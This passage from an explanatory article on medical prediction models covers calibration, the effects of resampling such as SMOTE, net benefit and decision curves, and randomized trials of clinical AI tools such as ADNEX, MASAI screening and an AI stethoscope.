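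The study shows that a model with a perfect AUC can still be poorly calibrated. It is too small to show how often this happens, and Eniolade acknowledges that the dataset is too easy to be a realistic test.

Eniolade also applied the recalibrated models to 97 patients from a Boston hospital, 24% of whom had the disease, compared with 63% in the Indian data. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing, so each was filled in with the same typical value for every patient. AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.58, and the average calibration error rose to between 68 and 76 percentage points. With 24% of patients ill, an overestimate of 76 points means that the model gave nearly everyone a risk close to 100%. This may also explain part of the drop in AUC, since patients with the same predicted risk count as ties, which pull the AUC towards 0.5. Eniolade presents the exercise as a stress test, not an estimate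 of how the models would perform in practice. But it does show that recalibration holds only for patients similar to those it was based on.

### Training on artificially balanced data

Some calibration failures result from a deliberate choice. When a condition is rare, developers often "balance" the training data so that half the patients have it. They can randomly discard records of people without the condition (undersampling), duplicate records of people who have it (oversampling), or invent new cases. The best-known method for inventing them is SMOTE, which creates an artificial patient partway between two similar real ones. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, count more than 34,000 works that cite the original SMOTE paper.

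Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, tested all three methods on ten medical datasets with 605,842 patients. They trained each model on the original data and again on balanced data, then compared the versions on patients whose data they had left unbalanced. AUC typically fell by 0.002 to 0.01, depending on the method, but calibration usually became much worse.

One of the datasets covers 45,431 American adults, 4% of whom had diabetes without knowing it. A model trained on the original data had an AUC of 0.83 and a calibration intercept of −0.20. When the training data were undersampled, the AUC was still 0.83, but the intercept was −3.42, so the predicted odds of diabetes were about 31 times too high.

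Undersampling should produce an error of about this size. The original data had 24 people without diabetes for each person with it, and undersampling reduced this to one. That multiplies the odds of diabetes by 24 in every group of patients, so someone with a true risk of 4% gets a prediction of 50%. The natural logarithm of 24 is 3.18, close to the measured error of 3.42. The order of the patients hardly changes, so the error doesn't show up in the AUC.

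Developers balance their data mainly because a model trained on data with few cases seldom predicts a risk above 50%, the default threshold in much software, and so appears to miss nearly all of them. Lowering the threshold solves this without distorting the predicted risks. Andersen and colleagues recommend this, and the evidence supports it.

Developers who have already undersampled could in theory correct the predicted odds by dividing them by 24, but a fixed correction is not always enough. In the same diabetes data, SMOTE reduced the AUC of another model from 0.84 to 0.73 and its calibration slope from 0.98 to 0.17. Dividing the odds by a constant changes only the model's intercept, so it cannot repair either. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, studied models built from many decision trees and advises recalibrating them on real data whenever their predicted risks guide decisions.

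The one clear exception on AUC was the model for low blood sugar in intensive care, where undersampling raised the AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 but worsened the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118. That model was also poorly calibrated when trained on the original data, with a slope of 0.11, so leaving the data unbalanced does not guarantee good calibration.

Intharah and colleagues reviewed independent studies of SMOTE and related methods, and also conclude that balancing the data damages calibration. They want researchers who propose a new balancing method to report how it affects calibration.

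### Calibrated but useless

A model can also be well calibrated and have no discrimination. Suppose it gives every woman in transIOTA a risk of 48.5%, the prevalence in the study. The observed-to-expected ratio is 1, and the model also passes the moderate test, since 48.5% of the women with a predicted risk of 48.5% have a malignant tumour. But every pair is tied, so the AUC is 0.5, and every woman would have extensive surgery at the 10% threshold.

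The Brier score of this model is 0.25, about twice that of ADNEX. The score gets worse when either discrimination or calibration is poor, so readers cannot tell from the score whether the model needs recalibration or predictors that discriminate better.

Few published models are this extreme, but many discriminate only moderately. The 2019 paper gives breast cancer models as an example and argues that calibration is especially important when such models guide decisions. A woman deciding what to do about her risk needs to know how large it is, even if many women who will never develop the disease have the same predicted risk.

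### Why one patient's risk stays uncertain

Good calibration is a property of groups. A predicted risk of 20% describes how often the condition occurs among people given that prediction, and another model may group them differently. In the earlier example of 200 women with a predicted risk of 20%, a model that took menopause into account would give half of them a risk of 10% and the other half 30%. Both models would be calibrated, but each woman's risk would differ between them.

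In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) measured how large such differences can be. They set aside 100 women with ovarian tumours from a hospital in Leuven, Belgium, and trained thousands of models to predict whether those women's tumours were malignant. All the models used the same six predictors, including age, CA125 and tumour size.

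The researchers varied the choices a team makes when developing a model. They combined 33 ways of building the model, including logistic regression and two methods based on decision trees, with six ways of measuring the tumour and filling in missing CA125 values, and with training data from three hospitals, in Leuven, Rome and Malmö. For each of the 594 combinations, they trained a model on each of 100 random samples, giving 59,400 models, and then repeated this with larger samples. Because the hospitals had only about 1,000 patients each, they trained the models on artificial patients that resembled the real ones.

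For each of the 100 women, the researchers recorded the range that contained the middle 95% of her predicted risks and counted how many models' predictions fell on the opposite side of the 10% threshold from the majority.

| Models compared | Training patients | Average range of a woman's risk | Models that disagreed with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 built in the same way | 400 | 22 points | 6% |
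| 100 built in the same way | 10,000 | 4 points | 1% |
| All 59,400 | 400 | 46 points | 12% |
| All 59,400 | 10,000 | 39 points | 11% |

The average AUC was 0.92 or 0.93 in every row. More training data nearly removed the differences between models built in the same way, but did little to reduce those due to the researchers' choices and the hospital. For one woman, the predicted risks covered almost the entire scale from 0% to 100%. A confidence interval around a predicted risk normally reflects only the kind of uncertainty in the first two rows, so it can look reassuringly narrow.

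The 39 points probably overstate the disagreement between models that a careful team would publish. Some of the 59,400 models used methods that statisticians discourage, such as reducing age to "above or below the median", and the worst model had an AUC of 0.83. Among logistic regressions trained on 10,000 patients that differed only in how the researchers built them, the range averaged 11 points but reached 44 for one woman. Malignant tumours were also common in these data, and the ranges would be narrower for a rare condition. On the other hand, Barreñada and colleagues used the same six predictors in every model, whereas real teams choose different ones.

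A model can lead to better decisions on average even if another, equally good model would give many of the same patients a different risk. Barreñada and colleagues argue that doctors should take this uncertainty into account when they discuss treatment with a patient, not that they should stop using such models. A gynaecologist whose model is well calibrated can tell a woman that about 20 in 100 women with her result have a malignant tumour, but it would be wrong to call 20% her own exact risk, because another good model might put her below the 10% threshold.

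## Net benefit: whether decisions based on the model are better

Papers often report a high AUC and conclude that doctors should use the model. That argument depends on several premises, most of them usually unstated:

1. *The model has a high AUC in the patients it is meant for.* A good external validation can establish this.
2. *It therefore usually gives sick patients higher scores than healthy ones.* This follows from the definition of AUC.
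3. *At the threshold doctors will use, it therefore separates the two groups well.* This does not follow, because a model with a high AUC can be so poorly calibrated that the threshold flags nobody.
4. *The cases it finds are worth the false alarms.* This depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which AUC does not measure.
5. *Decisions made with the model are therefore better than decisions made without it.* This requires a comparison with what doctors would otherwise do, such as treating everyone or treating no one.

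The clinic with 10,000 patients and a model with an AUC of 0.90 shows why the fourth premise matters. At a specificity of 90%, the model found 70 of the 100 cases and raised 990 false alarms. If finding one case is worth nine false alarms, the 990 false alarms do as much harm as finding 110 cases would do good. The model found fewer cases than that, so the clinic would do better to flag nobody. If finding one case is worth 50 false alarms, the harm equals the benefit of finding only about 20 cases, and the model is well worth using.

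Van Calster and colleagues reject the argument even for a model that is also well calibrated, and they say no AUC is high enough to make a model "useful". They recommend also calculating net benefit, which takes a threshold and the harms of errors into account and compares the model with simple alternatives. (Whether patients actually do better is a matter for trials.)

### The trade behind a threshold

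Suppose a gynaecologist finds the arguments for and against extensive surgery evenly balanced when a woman has a 10% risk of a malignant tumour. Of 100 such women, 10 would need the operation and 90 would not, so the total benefit to the 10 must equal the total harm to the 90. The benefit of treating one malignant tumour correctly therefore equals the harm of nine unnecessary extensive operations.

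In general, a threshold of t means that one true positive is worth (1 − t)/t false positives, which is 19 at a threshold of 5%, four at 20%, and one and a half at 40%. Clinicians from several countries told Van Calster and colleagues that reasonable thresholds for ADNEX range from 5% to 40%, so some would accept more than ten times as many unnecessary operations per tumour as others.

The calculation also works in reverse, from harms to a threshold. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) estimate that 95 in 100 women would die or become seriously ill if doctors missed their malignant tumour, compared with 15 in 100 if doctors found and treated it. They estimate the same outcomes for 5 in 100 women whose benign tumour is treated as malignant. Finding and treating malignant tumours therefore prevents 80 bad outcomes per 100 women,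 16 times the 5 caused by false alarms. The threshold is 1/(1 + 16), or about 6%. These estimates are rough, and the threshold is sensitive to them. If false alarms did twice as much harm, it would be 11%.

The trade applies to patients at the threshold, not to the average flagged patient. Janssens raised this question in the exchange over ROC plots, and Van Calster and colleagues answered it in their 2020 reply. In transIOTA, ADNEX raised 164 false alarms and found 414 malignant tumours, or about 0.4 false alarms per tumour. That ratio is far below nine, but it does not mean the threshold should be lower. The study had about one benign tumour for each malignant one, so applying the limit of nine to the whole group would justify extensive surgery for all 894 women, even those with almost no risk.

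### Net benefit for ADNEX

Let B be the benefit of a true positive and H the harm of a false positive. At the threshold the two balance, so t × B = (1 − t) × H, and H is t/(1 − t) times B. The total value of a model's decisions is TP × B − FP × H, where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. Dividing by B and by the number of patients, n, gives

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

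The formula has no separate term for missed cases because the number of sick patients is fixed, and each missed case means one fewer true positive. Net benefit is highest when a model finds every case with no false alarms, and it then equals the prevalence.

At the 10% threshold, each false positive counts as one-ninth of a true positive. For ADNEX, net benefit is 414/894 − (164/894) × 1/9, or 0.443.

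| Who has extensive surgery | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women flagged by ADNEX | 414 | 164 | 0.443 |
| Everyone | 434 | 460 | 0.428 |
| No one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Malignant tumours were so common in this study that operating extensively on everyone would achieve almost all of ADNEX's advantage over operating extensively on no one. ADNEX's net benefit was 0.443, compared with 0.428 for operating extensively on everyone. The difference, 0.0144 before rounding, is equivalent to correctly treating 1.4 more malignant tumours per 100 women without any extra unnecessary operations.

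Multiplying the gap in net benefit by nine converts it to the equivalent of 13 fewer unnecessary extensive operations per 100 women, with no extra missed tumours. Compared with extensive surgery for everyone, ADNEX would actually spare 33 women in 100 an unnecessary extensive operation but miss malignant tumours in about two. If one missed tumour counts as much as nine unnecessary operations, those two or so missed tumours offset 20 of the 33 spared operations, which leaves the net 13. A patient deciding about surgery should hear both how many operations the model would spare and how many tumours it would miss.

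*Explainable, modality-adaptive radiomics for MGMT methylation prediction in high-grade glioma* gives the general formula for this conversion:

interventions avoided per 100 patients = (net benefit of model − net benefit of treating all) × (1 − t)/t × 100

The paper uses net benefit to evaluate a model that predicts a chemical change in a brain tumour's DNA, but it describes the treatment only as whatever doctors would do for patients with that change. Without a specific treatment, nobody can say how much harm a false positive does or which threshold makes sense. Hoessly (2026) warns in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* that net benefit becomes arbitrary in such cases.

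Net benefit also avoids a problem with accuracy, which counts a missed tumour and a false alarm as equal errors. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, its accuracy fell, but its net benefit rose very slightly, from 0.443 to 0.444, because the 13 extra tumours it found counted for a little more than the 105 extra false alarms.

### Reading a decision curve

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, with separate lines for using the model, treating everyone and treating no one. Wynants and colleagues list ADNEX's sensitivity and specificity at several thresholds for an earlier group of women, 41% of whom had malignant tumours. The table shows approximate points on the curve calculated from these figures, as net true positives per 100 women.

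| Threshold | ADNEX | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 | 34 | 0 |
| 20% | 35 | 26 | 0 |
| 31% | 32 | 14 | 0 |
| 41% | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 25 | −18 | 0 |

To use the curve, a doctor finds the threshold that matches their view of the harms and picks the strategy with the highest line there. The line for treating everyone falls as the threshold rises, because each false alarm counts for more, and it reaches zero where the threshold equals the prevalence. A model therefore has to beat treating everyone at thresholds below the prevalence and treating no one at thresholds above it. ADNEX's lead is smallest at a threshold of 10%, since doctors who are very worried about missing a tumour would operate extensively on most of these women anyway.

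Many readers still find decision curves confusing. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) suggest labelling the vertical axis "benefit" and the horizontal axis "preference".

Hoessly shows that both comparisons can be made with familiar percentages. A model is better than treating no one if its PPV is above the threshold, and better than treating everyone if the share of unflagged patients who have the condition is below the threshold. ADNEX is better than both at a 10% threshold, with a PPV of 72% and malignant tumours in 6% of the women it did not flag.

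A model that underestimates risk can fail to improve on treating everyone because it misses too many sick patients, while one that overestimates risk can fail to improve on treating no one because it flags too many healthy patients. Hoessly also describes a model for seriously ill hospital patients that used only age and blood pressure as predictors. It was no better than treating everyone at thresholds between about 10% and 23%.

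### A lower AUC with a higher net benefit

In their 2020 reply, Van Calster and colleagues simulated two models for men who have had chemotherapy for testicular cancer. The models predict whether any tumour tissue remains, which surgeons could remove. Of the 100,000 simulated patients, 55% had remaining tumour tissue. The threshold for surgery was a predicted risk of 20%, and both models were well calibrated. The net benefits in the table are calculated from the published sensitivities and specificities.

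| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Sensitivity at 20% | 96.7% | 97.0% |
| Specificity at 20% | 26.4% | 19.1% |
| Net benefit at 20% | 0.449 | 0.442 |

At a risk threshold of 20%, model B finds about two more men with remaining tumour tissue per 1,000 patients than model A, but leads to 33 more unnecessary operations. At this threshold, 33 unnecessary operations count as much as about eight missed cases, so model A is better despite its lower AUC. Model B's ROC curve is higher at low false-positive rates, where only patients with high scores are flagged. That raises its AUC but does not help a surgeon who operates at a risk of 20%.

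The gap is small, less than one net true positive per 100 patients. Operating on everyone would have a net benefit of 0.438. The example shows that the model with the higher AUC can be the worse choice, but it doesn't show that this is common.

Van Calster and colleagues then changed model A so that it greatly underestimated the risks, as if its developers had built it where remaining tumour tissue was much rarer. Its ROC curve and AUC stayed the same, but model B now had the higher net benefit at the 20% threshold.

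A difference between two models can also be clearer at the decision threshold than in the AUC. When Verbakel and colleagues compared two models for the same decision in real patients, the difference in AUC was too uncertain to show which was better. But at the 20% threshold, the larger model's specificity was 8.9 percentage points higher (95% interval 4.2 to 13.6), with almost the same sensitivity.

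In *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, Chi and Birbil (2026) calculate versions of AUC and net benefit from the same fixed set of thresholds. They prove that the highest possible average net benefit across those thresholds rises with AUC, but the lower limit in their theorem is the same for every AUC.

For example, suppose half the patients are sick and the thresholds are 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. By their formula, the average net benefit can be at most 0.36 with an AUC of 0.70 and at most 0.44 with an AUC of 0.90. The lower limit is −0.54 in both cases.

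The lower limit on average net benefit does not rise with AUC, because even a model that ranks every patient perfectly can predict badly wrong risks. But Chi and Birbil show that a model with a high average net benefit must also discriminate well, so a low AUC is a good reason to doubt that a model will be useful across a range of thresholds.

### The case against AUC in CT colonography

CT colonography scans the bowel for cancers and for polyps, which are growths that can become cancerous. Halligan, Altman and Mallett (2015) argue in *Disadvantages of using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* that AUC is a poor measure for such tests. Their evidence comes from a study of software that helps radiologists find polyps. Ten radiologists read scans from 107 patients with and without the software, and 60 of the patients had polyps. The team had to use AUC as the main outcome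 because it was seeking approval from the US Food and Drug Administration.

Radiologists normally report whether they see a polyp, but calculating an AUC requires a score for every patient. The researchers therefore asked the radiologists to rate their confidence in each possible polyp from 1 to 100. When the radiologists saw nothing, they usually gave no score, and the researchers entered a zero. Depending on the radiologist, only 15% to 47% of patients had scores that affected the ROC curve.

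The radiologists also raised very few false alarms, typically in two patients each when working without the software. The data therefore covered only the left edge of the ROC plot. Statistical programs had to extrapolate the curve to higher false-positive rates, and most of the area under the curve came from that extrapolated part.

Mallett, Halligan and colleagues (2014), in *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, show how much the extrapolation mattered. One radiologist's AUC was 0.74 when the team counted pairs, but 0.92 or 0.95 when it used two different curve-fitting programs. Studies of this kind often look for differences of only about 0.07 between tests. In another case, the team raised the confidence scores of a radiologist's two false alarms from 40 and 50 to 70. This made the mistakes worse, yet the fitted AUC rose from 0.84 to 0.96, which could not happen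 when counting pairs.

AUC was also misleading about which radiologists benefited from the software. One radiologist's sensitivity rose by 21 percentage points and specificity fell by 15, which most patients would probably consider a good trade, but the AUC fell. Another had no gain in sensitivity and a 4-point gain in specificity, but had one of the largest increases in AUC.

Mallett and colleagues chose five of the ten radiologists to illustrate these problems, so their results do not show how common the problems are. Most of the problems come from asking people for confidence scores. A model such as ADNEX gives every patient a score, and researchers can calculate its AUC by counting pairs, without fitting a curve. But AUC ignores prevalence and the different harms of missed cases and false alarms, and that criticism applies equally to AI models.

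Those harms can be very unequal. Halligan and colleagues cite a study in which patients and health professionals would accept 2,250 false positives to find one more bowel cancer, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.04%. In a later study of the software, with 16 radiologists and 112 patients, the team measured net benefit instead of AUC:

net benefit = change in sensitivity + change in specificity × (1/W) × (1 − p)/p

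Here p is the prevalence and W is the number of false positives that one true positive is worth. This version gives the result per patient with polyps instead of per patient tested. The team consulted colleagues and set W at 3, which gave the software a net benefit of 6.2% (95% interval 3.1% to 9.3%). This is equivalent to finding polyps in about six more of every 100 patients who have them, with no extra false positives.

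Halligan and colleagues later concluded that 3 was far too low and that they had underestimated the software's benefit. But 2,250 was the value for finding a cancer, and the software was used to detect polyps, most of which never become cancerous. A suitable value for polyps is probably between 3 and 2,250. Halligan and colleagues still consider AUC useful early in a test's development, before its clinical use is settled, especially if the test does not depend on a reader's judgement.

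### Objections to net benefit

The disagreement over W raises the objection that there may be no single correct threshold. Some patients fear surgery more than others, and some hospitals have longer waiting lists. Official advice also changes. Wynants and colleagues note that American heart associations lowered the threshold for preventive treatment in 2013, and another US panel later set a higher one.

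A decision curve largely answers this objection, because it shows results for the whole range of reasonable thresholds. In transIOTA, ADNEX had a higher net benefit than treating everyone or no one at every threshold from 5% to 40%, so clinicians who disagree about the threshold can still agree that the model beats both. If the lines cross within the range, the best choice depends on the patient's preferences. Researchers must choose the range on clinical grounds before seeing the curve. *Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy* (2025) instead defined the reasonable range as the thresholds at which its model beat treating everyone or no one, which guaranteed a favorable result.

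Another objection is that net benefit is hard to interpret. Few doctors would know what 0.443 means, and the gap of 0.0144 sounds negligible. Converting the gap into operations avoided helps, as does the "test tradeoff", the number of patients who must be tested for each net true positive gained. For ADNEX compared with treating everyone, this is 1/0.0144, or about 69 women. Scanning 69 women and measuring their CA125 is probably worth the equivalent of one more correctly treated tumour, since these women would have a scan anyway.

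Researchers also disagree about whether decision curves should show statistical uncertainty. Hoessly recommends it, while Van Calster and colleagues say that confidence intervals for net benefit conflict with the principles of decision analysis, under which doctors should choose the option with the best expected result even when the evidence is uncertain. The intervals are also easy to misread. ADNEX's runs from 0.411 to 0.475, which includes the 0.428 for treating everyone, but much of that uncertainty is about how common malignant tumours are, which affects both strategies. A rough calculation for the difference in net benefit between the two gives an interval of 0.004 to 0.025, entirely in ADNEX's favour.

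Some researchers prefer expected cost, which adds up missed cases and false alarms, weighted by their harms, at the threshold that gives the lowest total in the data. When a missed tumour counts as much as nine false alarms, the best threshold for ADNEX is 6% before recalibration and 15% afterwards, but the expected cost is the same. Expected cost therefore shows how well a model could work if a hospital found the ideal threshold for its own patients, while net benefit shows how well it works if doctors treat the predicted risks as accurate, as most people do with a risk calculator.

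### The Youden index

Many papers choose a threshold by maximizing the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The diabetic retinopathy paper does this "as is usual", although it also includes a decision curve. The method implies a judgement about harms, even though it appears to avoid one.

The index gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity. If 100 of 10,000 people are sick, one point of sensitivity is one sick person and one point of specificity is 99 healthy people, so the index gives finding one case as much weight as avoiding 99 false alarms. If half the people were sick, finding one case would have the same weight as avoiding one false alarm. The relative weight depends entirely on prevalence, even if the disease and its treatment are the same in both groups.

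For a calibrated model, the threshold that maximizes the index equals the prevalence, which was 41% in the group of women described by Wynants and colleagues. At that threshold, ADNEX would miss 17% of malignant tumours, compared with 3% at a threshold of 10%. Few gynaecologists would choose 41%, because it implies that correctly treating one malignant tumour is worth less than one and a half unnecessary operations. The threshold with the highest index also varies by chance between samples, especially in small studies.

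### The STRATOS recommendation

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* is guidance from STRATOS, an international initiative to improve the analysis of observational studies. It recommends that studies of predictive AI for medical decisions report four things:

- the AUC
- a calibration plot
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit with a decision curve
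- a plot of the predicted risks of people with the condition and people without it

AUC stays on the list because, together with the calibration plot, it shows whether a model needs better predictors or only recalibration. The risk plot shows details that AUC does not. For ADNEX, most women with benign tumours had very low predicted risks, while the risks for women with malignant tumours varied much more.

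The guidance advises against accuracy and the Youden index because a model with incorrect risks can score better on them than one with correct risks. ADNEX, for example, had higher accuracy before recalibration than after. The guidance treats sensitivity and specificity as optional, along with PPV and negative predictive value, and says studies should report each pair together. That is reasonable for judging a model, but a clinic preparing to use one still needs the PPV at its own threshold and prevalence.

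## What happens to patients when a model is used

Net benefit is calculated, not measured by following patients. The calculation that gives 0.443 for ADNEX assumes that every woman with a predicted risk of 10% or more has extensive surgery, that no other woman does, and that the operation helps or harms each woman who has it as much as the 10% threshold implies. A hospital that installs a model gets the calculated benefit only if staff see the predicted risk and act on it, the action works, and they would not have done the same without the model.

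Doctors often don't act on a model's predictions. At Vanderbilt University's children's hospital, Walker and colleagues developed a model that predicts which inpatients will get a blood clot. Its AUC in validation was 0.90 (Healio, *AI model could help identify children at higher risk for blood clots*, 2024). The team then tested it in a randomized trial with 17,427 patients (*Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children*). In the group with the model, a specialist reviewed the predictions and recommended preventive blood thinners in 287 hospital stays, but the children's own doctors agreed in only 74. Clots developed in 77 patients in that group and 58 in the group without the model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even if one in ten of the 74 treated children would otherwise have had a clot,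 and the drug had worked every time, it would have prevented only about seven clots.

Acting on a model's warning may also fail to prevent the harm that matters. *Year in Review 2025* describes a trial by Habicher and colleagues with 150 patients having lung surgery. In one group, anaesthetists followed a set treatment plan when a model warned that a patient's blood pressure was likely to fall. These patients had fewer and shorter episodes of low blood pressure than those who had standard care, but 5 of 75 developed kidney injury, compared with 3 of 71 in the standard care group. Eight cases are too few to show whether the warnings protect the kidneys, but they illustrate why a trial has to count kidney injuries as well as measure blood pressure.

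A warning also adds little if doctors have already noticed the problem, as they often had with the Epic Sepsis Model. Even when a warning is useful, the hospital may be unable to act on it any sooner. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested software that moves abnormal chest X-rays to the front of the radiologists' queue. Five English hospital trusts switched this function on or off on randomly chosen days, and the analysis covered 93,326 X-rays. The median time to a radiologist's report was 34 hours with the function on and 47 with it off. But the median wait for a CT scan was 53 days in both cases, and the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis did not clearly differ, at 44 days with the function on and 46 with it off.

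"The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next," Woznitza said in a statement from UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial. An earlier, smaller study by members of the same team supports this explanation. When radiographers read the X-ray immediately and could send the patient for a CT scan the same day, the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32.

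### A harmful model with a rising AUC

A model can also make patients worse off while its AUC goes up. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to give it only to patients likely to live long enough to make it worthwhile. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model gives them a low chance of survival and the centre stops treating them.

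But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones. The centre now withholds radiotherapy from the patients who benefit from it and continues to give it to those who don't.

Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and that losing radiotherapy halves survival among those with fast-growing tumours (the numbers are invented):

| | Before the model | After the model |
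|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour, alive at six months | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Fast-growing tumour, alive at six months | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUC for predicting survival | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The model gives only two scores, so its AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Before the change, 60% of the survivors had slow-growing tumours and 60% of those who died had fast-growing ones. Afterwards, the figures were 75% (60 of 80) and 67% (80 of 120). The model now separates the two groups better because 20 more people died.

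Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model, together with its threshold, self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is the same as before or higher. They call it harmful if some group of patients does worse than under the old policy. Their proof covers a deliberately simple setting:

- The model uses one yes-or-no feature to predict a yes-or-no outcome.
- Before the model, doctors treated either everyone or no one.
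- Afterwards, they treat exactly those patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above the threshold, which is some of the patients but not all.
- The mix of patients stays the same.

The main result is that, in this setting, some models are both harmful and self-fulfilling. If the predicted outcome is a good one, such as survival, and the treatment never reduces anyone's chance of it, the model is always self-fulfilling. This is true whether its AUC on past data was high or low, so a good result in external validation does not prevent it.

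A higher AUC does not prove harm either. If the centre had previously treated no one, and radiotherapy did help patients with slow-growing tumours, treating them would extend the lives of the group that already survived longer. This would benefit patients, and it would also raise the AUC by widening the gap in survival between the groups. A hospital has to know which patients it treated before to tell this case from the harmful one.

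The radiotherapy example is hypothetical, and van Amsterdam and colleagues don't show that a real model has done this kind of damage. But doctors do make decisions of this type. They mention the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor prognosis from intensive treatment. In the paper's simulations, harmful models could raise the AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme assumptions about the treatment.

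### A falling AUC after successful treatment

A model's AUC falls when doctors treat the patients it ranks at highest risk and the treatment works. Suppose a model gives 100 people a 40% risk of a heart attack and another 100 a 10% risk, and both predictions are right. The AUC is 0.70. Doctors then give the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. That group has 20 heart attacks instead of 40, and the AUC falls to 0.60 because the two groups now differ less. If the drug reduced the high-risk group's rate to 10%, the AUC would be 0.50. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC would then switch it off, although using it had prevented 30 heart attacks.

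Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that successful treatment prompted by a model could partly explain low AUCs such as the Epic Sepsis Model's. One way to check is to measure the AUC in patients whose doctors did not receive the predictions. The Vanderbilt team did this in its control group and found an AUC of 0.80, so the drop from 0.90 is hard to attribute to such treatment.

Calibration changes as well. In the heart attack example, the high-risk group's predicted risk is still 40%, but only 20% now have a heart attack. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, but only 20% do. The paper's second result is that a model calibrated on past data stays calibrated after deployment only if, in each group, either the treatment did not change or the change made no difference to the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude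 that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions.

That conclusion holds only for the outcome the model predicts. If the cancer centre had instead withheld radiotherapy from patients with slow-growing tumours, their survival and the model's calibration would have stayed the same, but 100 people would have avoided the side effects. The result also doesn't count against a diagnostic model such as ADNEX. Surgery can't change whether a tumour was malignant, so ADNEX could remain perfectly calibrated while helping doctors choose better operations.

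The simple setting limits both results. Real models combine many features, doctors already treat some patients and not others, and they don't always follow the model. Patients with the same predicted risk can also respond differently, so a benefit to some may cancel out harm to others and leave calibration unchanged. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave these cases to future work. The examples still show that a hospital can't tell from a model's AUC alone whether the model is helping patients.

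Comparing patients' outcomes before and after a model's introduction is better, but other things may have changed at the same time. *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026) reports that the death rate among high-risk patients at 11 hospitals fell from 23.1% to 18.6% with an AI warning system. Without random assignment, it is hard to know how much of the fall the system caused. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomized trial, in which groups of staff are randomly assigned to work with or without the model.

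### Trials that found a benefit

The MASAI trial tested AI in Swedish breast cancer screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also helped them find suspicious areas.

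| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, but it rules out an increase of 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

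It is less clear how much the women gained. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but reduced interval cancers by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and treating those would have been unnecessary. As Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or such overdiagnosis.

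Another trial, of a system called CONCERN, did measure deaths. According to Columbia University's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, the system uses patterns in nurses' records, which can change before a patient's vital signs do, to predict which hospital patients are deteriorating. Researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to use the system or not. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in units with the system and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients.

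### A stethoscope that doctors seldom used

An AI stethoscope had an AUC of 0.85 for detecting a weakly pumping heart in a study of 2,960 American adults, according to *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection*. *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* by Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) reports a trial of whether giving the device to British general practitioners would lead to more diagnoses of heart failure. Of 205 practices, 96 received the stethoscopes and training, and 109 continued as usual. Over 12 months, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses in practices with the device was 0.94 times the rate in the others (95% interval 0.86 to 1.02).

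The researchers mainly blame low use. In Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Kelshiker says use declined in some practices because the device added steps and did not work well with electronic records. The practices recorded 12,725 examinations among 701,933 registered patients, or fewer than two per 100. But that is about 133 per practice, more than twice the minimum of 60 a year that the team assumed in the trial's 2025 protocol.

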